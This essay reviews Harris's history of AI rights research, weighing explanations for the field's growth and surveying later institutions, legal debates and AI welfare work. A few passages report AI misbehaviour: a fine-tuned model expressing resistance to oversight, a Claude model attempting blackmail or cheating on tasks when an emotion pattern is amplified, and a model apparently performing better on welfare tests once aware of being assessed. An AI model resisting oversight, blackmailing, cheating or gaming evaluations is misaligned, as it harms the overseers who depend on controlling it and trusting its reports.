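The first of Harris's four explanations is influential authors. Floridi, Bostrom, Gunkel, Coeckelbergh and a few others opened up discussion in their own strands of the research. Later researchers may have become interested through their work, or seen from it that an academic could write about the subject and remain respectable. Harris notes that this doesn't explain what interested the pioneers, and suggests interviewing both them and the later researchers.

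Judging by the yearly counts, the gap between the pioneers' work and the growth in research was longer than Harris supposed. Floridi published his first paper on information ethics in the late 1990s, and output didn't grow rapidly until more than a decade later. The pioneers could still have contributed to that growth, because influence can be slow. Floridi's five most influential publications on the subject averaged only 15 citations a year in their first five years, and in 2004 Mikko Siponen found it "odd" that so few people had taken up Floridi's work.

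Gunkel's and Coeckelbergh's work fits the later date better. Coeckelbergh's paper on robot rights came out in 2010 and Gunkel's *The Machine Question* in 2012, when yearly output jumped from 9 items to 17. A symposium of the same name also took place that year and may have prompted papers that people would otherwise have written later or not at all. The pioneers did not produce the growth alone, since even Gunkel wrote only about 5% of the searchable items.

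### Did technology drive it?

Authors constantly justify their papers by saying that robots and AI systems are becoming more capable and more common. Harris also notices that bursts of technical work seem to have set off ethical discussions, as with AI in the 1950s and 1960s, artificial life in the 1990s and synthetic biology in the 2000s. In 2010, for instance, Thomas Douglas and Julian Savulescu worried that people might misjudge the moral status of organisms that are partly machines. They cited none of the other work covered in Harris's history or the 2021 review, although Savulescu had edited a book with Bostrom a year earlier.

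Harris concludes that technology may have contributed to the research's growth but can't explain it alone, because the timing doesn't match. Computing power had been growing exponentially for decades before the research took off, while installations of industrial robots and advertisements for AI jobs grew only linearly in the 2010s.

This objection is much weaker with the later starting date. Harris reports elsewhere that the number of peer-reviewed AI publications grew exponentially in the 2010s but not in the 2000s, and that ethics keywords in the titles of AI conference papers followed a similar pattern. Both trends closely resemble the yearly counts in the table. Harris uses these figures only to show that one topic can depart from the general trend in publishing, but they also suggest that writing about AI rights grew along with overall interest in AI.

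Anyone who compares enough trends will find one that matches, so some caution is needed. Harris looked through a long report of AI statistics and found that US government spending on AI contracts most closely matched the running total. For AI publications, at least, it is easy to see how one trend would lead to the other.

Harris also argues from independent discovery. Several strands of the research seem to have arisen without their authors knowing of each other. If so, something must have led them all to the same question, and the spread of technology is a plausible cause.

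This argument rests on missing citations, but authors sometimes leave out work they know. Even if they did not know each other's work, they may have read the same books. Willick and Michael LaChat, who wrote about AI and personhood in 1986, did not cite each other, but both cited Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think*. Freitas and Fields both referred to Hilary Putnam's article on the "civil rights of robots". McNally and Inayatullah drew on Christopher Stone's article about trees, as did Solum. Science fiction was available to everyone. So there may well be a common cause, but it could be a shared body of ideas about minds and rights that had been around since the 1960s and 1970s.

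Chance could also explain some of it. As the number of academics grows, more of them will come across any given question, even without a particular prompt. The early legal articles are spread over more than a decade, roughly as one would expect from occasional curiosity. The tighter clusters are harder to explain by chance. Christoph Bartneck's team and Mel Slater's published their versions of Milgram's obedience experiment within about a year of each other, and Gunkel, Søraker and Duffy all published relational ideas about machines in 2006. By then researchers had sociable robots and convincing virtual characters to work with, so technology explains these cases better than it explains the work of Lehman-Wilzig and Willick.

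### Did the news drive it?

In 2006 a paper commissioned for the British government suggested that robots might be granted rights in 20 to 50 years. McNally and Inayatullah had made much the same forecast in 1988. South Korea proposed a "robot ethics charter" in 2007. The most famous events came in 2017, when the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually have the status of "electronic persons" and Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot called Sophia.

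Some academics were clearly responding to such events. Bennett and Daly (2020) presented their article as an answer to questions from a European Parliament committee. Other cases are less clear. Soon after the British paper, Bostrom and Torrance spoke at a symposium on robots and rights. The introduction to the proceedings mentions the paper in its first sentence but quotes Bill Gates in the next paragraph, so Harris can't tell what prompted the organisers.

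Harris doubts that news explains much of the growth. "European Parliament" and "Sophia" each appear in only 11.1% of the searchable items, the South Korean charter in 2.2%, and the name of the British body behind the 2006 paper in 1.9%. Harris adds that the earliest event that several authors mention came in 2006, after growth had begun, and that a single story should cause a brief spike rather than a lasting trend.

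The events of 2006 and 2007 came before the main growth, but yearly output then stayed flat until 2010, so they had little visible effect. The events of 2017 look more important, because output rose from 17 items that year to 40 in 2018 and 50 in 2019. The figure of 11.1% also understates their importance, because nearly half of the review's items came out before 2017 and could hardly have mentioned either event. Among the items from 2017 onwards, about a fifth mention each event.

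This still doesn't show that the news caused the growth. Output had reached 27 items in 2016, before either event, and some of the papers published in 2018 must have been under way earlier. Authors also like to open with a recent event to make their work look timely. A reasonable guess is that the 2017 events sped up existing growth, especially among lawyers, who had a concrete proposal to argue about.

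### Or did academics just publish more of everything?

Harris's last explanation is that the field may have grown largely because academia as a whole did. Researchers have found exponential growth in the numbers of academic papers, journals and researchers. If more people publish on every subject, more will publish on this one, particularly when older debates about animals, the environment and machine consciousness already pointed towards it.

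Harris notes that this cannot be the full explanation, because individual topics depart from the overall trend. Harris also searched Google Scholar year by year for "robot", "artificial intelligence" and the letter "e", using the last as a rough stand-in for everything in the database. The results looked quite different from the growth in AI rights research, though Harris doubts that Google Scholar's totals are reliable.

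A simpler objection is that two exponential curves can rise at very different speeds. The review has 6 items from 2010 and 50 from 2019, which is growth of about 27% a year. Estimates of growth in academic publishing as a whole are usually a few per cent a year. At 4%, output would grow by about 42% over those nine years, while the output on AI rights grew more than eightfold. The general expansion of academia therefore accounts for only a small part of the increase, even if the review missed a fair number of items from 2010.

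### How much can one history show?

Harris asks readers to treat the whole discussion of causes as "one interpretation" of the evidence. Harris draws on earlier work about the use of history to warn against relying heavily on supposed causes and effects in the past, or on strategic lessons from any single case.

The warning is justified here because the explanations are hard to separate. More AI research leads to more news about AI, and gives established authors more reason to return to the subject and new authors more reason to cite them. With only one field to study, we cannot remove one of these factors and see what happens to the rest. Interviews would help answer particular questions, such as whether Solum had heard of Lehman-Wilzig, but people don't always remember correctly where they got an idea decades ago.

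We would probably learn more by comparing AI rights research with other fields. Harris suggests studying the histories of AI ethics, AI alignment and animal ethics, among others. If papers on AI ethics in general also multiplied about eightfold between 2010 and 2019, the growth of AI rights research may not need its own explanation. If AI rights research grew much faster than that, there would be a stronger case that particular authors and events contributed to its growth.

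## What did the report advise, and what has happened since 2022?

Harris recommends four "levers" for increasing academic interest in AI rights. Researchers could copy the publication strategies of influential authors, join debates in neighbouring fields, create specialised institutions, and write more about legal rights. People have since done all four, though there is little sign that they were following Harris's advice.

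### Two ways to get cited

Harris sees two routes to influence. Bostrom, Slater and Solum wrote little about AI rights, but connected the subject to topics with bigger audiences. Gunkel and Floridi kept returning to AI rights and built up citations over time, even though many of their papers attracted little attention at first. Bartneck and Coeckelbergh fall between the two groups, according to Harris, who adds that the first route may only work for people with strong credentials.

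Harris started from successful authors and looked at what they had done, but to know whether a strategy works, we also need to know how many people tried it and failed. Harris gives one such case, Mackenzie, whose five papers had 23 citations in all. Chris Fields's little-cited 1987 article in a general journal is arguably another. An author with fourteen papers on the topic will also usually collect more citations than an author with one, even if persistence doesn't make any single paper more cited.

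Researchers still cite the authors Harris singled out. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites three of Gunkel's works, from 2012, 2014 and 2018. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, cite both Gunkel's *Robot Rights* and Solum's 1992 article. But Gunkel and Solum were already among the best-known names in the field in 2022, so a newcomer can learn very little from their continued success.

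### Joining neighbouring fields

The second lever has better support. The early articles that dealt only with rights for machines mostly got little attention for years, while many successful ones also discussed what machines might do to people. For example, Harris found that 32 items in the 2021 review cited a paper by Floridi and Jeff Sanders on the morality of artificial agents, which is mainly about machines as wrongdoers. Conferences on other subjects also helped, and Putnam, Lehman-Wilzig and Floridi all presented early drafts at them. Harris suggests watching for new fields and approaching their members early, which nobody did successfully with machine ethics.

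AI safety, the effort to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, is now the most important of these neighbouring fields. Some of its researchers have practical reasons to care how AI systems view their treatment. A mid-2026 issue of a newsletter on digital minds, by Will, Mitch and colleagues, describes an experiment in which James Chua's team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious. The model then expressed preferences that nobody had trained into it, including resistance to oversight. Such preferences matter for safety whether or not the model is conscious. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that legal rights would give AI systems less reason to "go rogue", so people could support such rights purely for human benefit.

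AI companies have also taken up the subject, Anthropic most of all. According to the first issue of the Digital Minds Newsletter, in 2025 the company let an outside group, Eleos AI Research, assess a model's welfare, and gave models a "bail button" for ending distressing tasks. Anthropic researchers later identified 171 patterns inside one Claude model that correspond to emotions, though they did not conclude that Claude feels anything. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to attempt blackmail or cheat on its tasks, and strengthening the "calm" pattern had the opposite effect.

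It is hard to know how much to trust the welfare assessments, because the company being assessed also trains the model that answers the questions. Anthropic described Claude Mythos as its "most psychologically settled" model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected that a later model in the series appeared happier once it realised the welfare team was asking, which suggests that models learn to do well on these tests. But Anthropic publishes enough for critics to notice such things.

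Consciousness researchers have also become involved, and most think today's systems are unlikely to be conscious. Will and colleagues report that experts on average put the chance that some AI system is already conscious at about 4.5%, which Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Eleos, considers roughly right. David Chalmers argues that no available test can settle the question. Researchers still have not solved Steve Torrance's 1984 problem of how to tell real pain from a perfect imitation, but far more of them now work on it.

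### Institutions of its own

In 2022 Harris saw a "striking lack" of specialised journals, conferences and research institutes. The 2012 symposium on Gunkel's *The Machine Question* was one of the few exceptions. Harris expected the field to need such resources to grow further, and thought they might also keep researchers from moving into the neighbouring fields they were trying to appeal to.

This recommendation draws on a general theory of scientific and intellectual movements that the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed in 2005. They argued that a movement is more likely to begin when high-status academics are unhappy with the prevailing ideas in their field. It is more likely to succeed if its members have access to jobs, prestige and organisations, have places to meet and recruit, and present their ideas in terms that appeal to colleagues outside the movement. Harris cites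 the theory only for the point about organisations. But the last condition closely resembles Harris's second lever, and Solum's success fits the emphasis on status, so the advice has some support beyond a single case.

The history gives weaker support to the third lever, because the field grew rapidly in the 2010s with almost no institutions of its own. Institutions may still help a field to last or to train people.

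By 2026 the gap had become much narrower. New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, which studies animals as well as AI, held a summit for about 80 people in April. Eleos held a conference on AI consciousness and welfare in Berkeley in November 2025 and planned a second for September 2026. PRISM, the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines, which received seed funding from the AI company Conscium, runs a podcast and helped write a beginner's guide. Will, Lucius and Bradford record two more organisations that started in early 2026: Reciprocal Research, which does experiments on AI consciousness, and Cambridge Digital Minds, which opened an online course that May.

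In 2025, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund formed the Digital Sentience Consortium, which made the first large funding call specifically for this area. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, the consortium offered research fellowships, career-transition fellowships and grants for applied projects. Longview opened another round in 2026 and named field-building as one of its top funding priorities. The young field therefore depends on a few donors, whose interests may shape what people study.

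AI rights research still seems to have no dedicated journal. The closest is probably the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, which already existed when Harris wrote. It published Thomas Metzinger's 2021 paper arguing for a moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering, and *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites that paper. But the journal's subject is consciousness, so it is not an obvious place to publish for a law professor or a psychologist studying how people treat robots.

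### Turning to the law

Harris argues for writing about legal rights mainly on the basis of citation counts. The 33 legal items in the 2021 review had a median of 9 citations, compared with 4 for all 294 items. Six of the legal items (18%) had 50 or more citations, compared with 34 of all items (12%).

The second comparison is very weak. If legal items were no different from the rest, we would expect about 3.8 of the 33 to have 50 or more citations, which is only about two fewer than the actual number. If we picked 33 items at random from the review, six or more would be that highly cited about one time in six. The medians are further apart, but Harris concedes that lawyers may cite more than other academics do. Harris also presents the articles by Lehman-Wilzig and by McNally and Inayatullah as examples of legal work that attracted many citations, but elsewhere as examples of work that languished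 because it ignored wider debates. Both can be true, since the citations eventually came, but that would mean a legal topic didn't attract readers quickly.

A better argument is Harris's suggestion that legal work is more immediately relevant to public policy. In the 2021 essay, Harris also describes an experiment on public support for robot rights. The most effective message seemed to be a list of non-human entities that already have legal personhood, such as a river in New Zealand.

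Since then the legal debate has grown and become more heated. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari have opposed rights or personhood for AI, and Bengio worries that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply that American law would allow an off-switch even for an AI with the fundamental rights of a natural person. (A corporation is an easier case, because the state can already dissolve it.) Governments may quarantine people, commit them to hospital or detain them before trial when public safety requires it. Suspending an AI while saving its weights and current state is similarly reversible, so Alexander and Simon think courts could balance it against the human right to safety, though permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

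Their argument depends on suspension being temporary. If a system failed its safety review and nobody switched it on again, suspension would differ little from deletion. Still, the argument shows that "rights" need not mean a right to keep running regardless of the danger.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for frontier AI would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They think the architecture of current systems makes consciousness unlikely. Even a conscious system of this kind, which may run as a swarm of copies, would in their view lack the right sort of consciousness for personhood. Alexander and Simon agree that current language models do not qualify as natural persons. The two pairs disagree mostly about whether the law should leave room for future systems.

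Several American states have passed or considered laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho and Utah bar courts and agencies from recognising AI, animals or nature as legal persons, which also rules out the kind of precedent that worked best in the experiment. Tennessee has excluded AI from its legal definitions of personhood. A Missouri bill to deny AI personhood passed the state senate in May 2026, but the House blocked it after objections from industry. In September a Kentucky legislator announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be used to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. A New Jersey bill, still in committee in November, would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. It follows a model law that treats chatbots as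 products and not people, according to Giella (2026) in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*.

By contrast, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a "non-human corporation" that would have legal personhood and be run by AI agents. The plan is meant to attract business through light taxes and no AI regulation, and has little to do with whether the agents can suffer.

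Harris was therefore right that legal questions would get attention, but attention is a poor measure of success for anyone who hopes to expand the moral circle. Matthew Liebman, who has analysed the Idaho and Utah laws, reads them as a backlash against efforts to expand it. The Kentucky and New Jersey bills look more like attempts to stop companies from escaping blame. In interviews with experts on the governance of digital minds, all 27 who were asked about state bans on AI personhood raised concerns.

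### From robot rights to digital minds

Many of these newer researchers no longer talk about "robot rights", a phrase that fits chatbots badly because they have no bodies. "AI welfare" shifts the question to whether anything can go well or badly for a system, which a company can investigate without taking a position on rights. "Digital minds" is broader and also covers simulated brains, which have long concerned Bostrom and Tomasik. The change was under way before chatbots became the main focus, since Harris used "digital minds" as an alternative to "artificial sentience" when introducing the report in 2022.

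The new terms make related research easier to miss. In the 2021 review, searches about suffering and searches about rights turned up largely different papers. Today, a search for only "AI welfare" could miss most of Gunkel's work, and a search for only "robot rights" could miss Anthropic's. Lawmakers mostly use a third term, "personhood". Researchers could easily go back to overlooking each other's work, even with newsletters and conferences.

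### Were chatbots the cause?

In June 2022, a few weeks before Harris published, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and Google fired him. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and soon a great many people were using chatbots that could talk about having feelings.

These events bear on two of Harris's explanations for the field's earlier growth, technology and news. Harris expected a single news story to cause only a brief spike in interest, and LaMDA alone might well have done no more than that, but chatbots keep making news. In January 2026 thousands of AI agents began posting on Moltbook, a social network for bots, and many appeared to debate whether they were conscious. Later that year the biologist Richard Dawkins spent three days talking to Claude and declared it conscious, which started a public argument among scientists and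 philosophers. A technology that regularly makes news could sustain interest in a way that one robot's citizenship could not, so it makes little sense to treat technology and news as competing explanations.

The timing fits this reasonably well. The newsletter's editors describe 2025, rather than 2022, as the year digital minds stopped being a niche topic. But the first large funding call also came that year, and donors were presumably responding to the same chatbots as everyone else. Extending the 2021 review's yearly counts beyond 2020 would at least show whether academic output jumped after ChatGPT or just kept climbing.

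### Did anyone take the advice?

Harris's report anticipated much of what happened, but there is no good evidence that it caused any of it. Some later writers use the Sentience Institute's research. *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites a paper that Harris wrote with Ali Ladak and Jacy Reese Anthis, and *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on the institute's public opinion surveys. This suggests that people read the institute's psychology and polling research, but it doesn't show that anyone has acted on its history of the field.

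The advice was also not distinctive enough for its influence to be traced. Harris cites earlier reports by Luke Muehlhauser and the charity Animal Ethics in support of building institutions, so a donor could have got the idea from them or from common sense. Similarly, Harris had already advised against public campaigning in 2021. Most of the experts in the 2026 interviews also preferred quiet institution-building to public advocacy. This is weak evidence that the advice was right, because the interviewers chose people already working on related questions, many of whom probably read the same things.

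### The objection about priorities

Some critics think the field has already grown too much. Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, argue that ethicists give too much attention to hypothetical machine suffering while existing systems harm people. Their examples include an American criminal justice tool that wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, and an Amazon recruiting system that marked down applicants from women's colleges.

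To measure the imbalance, they took two sets of publications from bibliographic databases, one on robot rights and moral status and one on reducing algorithmic bias. They then counted the research grants and policy documents linked to each.

| | Robot rights and moral status | Bias mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Unique grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Unique grants per publication | 0.143 | 0.434 |
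| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Policy documents per publication | 0.014 | 0.103 |

Karthikeyan and Boudourides's count of 9,694 publications cannot be compared directly with the 294 items Harris and Anthis found, so it does not show that the field has grown 33-fold. The 294 items run only to 2020 and are those that remained after screening. Just one of the searches behind them returned nearly as many raw hits as the new total. Karthikeyan and Boudourides name neither their databases nor their search terms, so nobody can tell how many of their publications would have passed Harris and Anthis's screening.

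Even taken at face value, the numbers don't support the charge very well. Research on bias receives about three times as many grants per publication as research on moral status, and over seven times as many mentions in policy. Funders and governments seem to be putting present harms first, which is what Karthikeyan and Boudourides want. They still count the gap as part of the "blind spot", because academics publish about as much on moral status as on bias. Elsewhere they call research on harm to people "comparatively underfunded", which is hard to reconcile with their own table.

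Grants per publication is also a poor measure of priorities across disciplines. A philosopher can write about the moral status of machines with little funding, while a team that audits hiring software may need to pay for data and programmers.

The charge would be stronger if ethicists or donors had moved from bias to moral status, but Karthikeyan and Boudourides say they are not claiming that one kind of work displaces the other. Their remaining judgement is that academics should write proportionally more about documented harms. That view is reasonable, and familiar from Joanna Bryson's work, but a count of publications can't establish the right proportion. The public doesn't seem distracted so far either. When the research group Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans about 16 possible concerns over AI, the suffering of AI systems came last by a wide margin.
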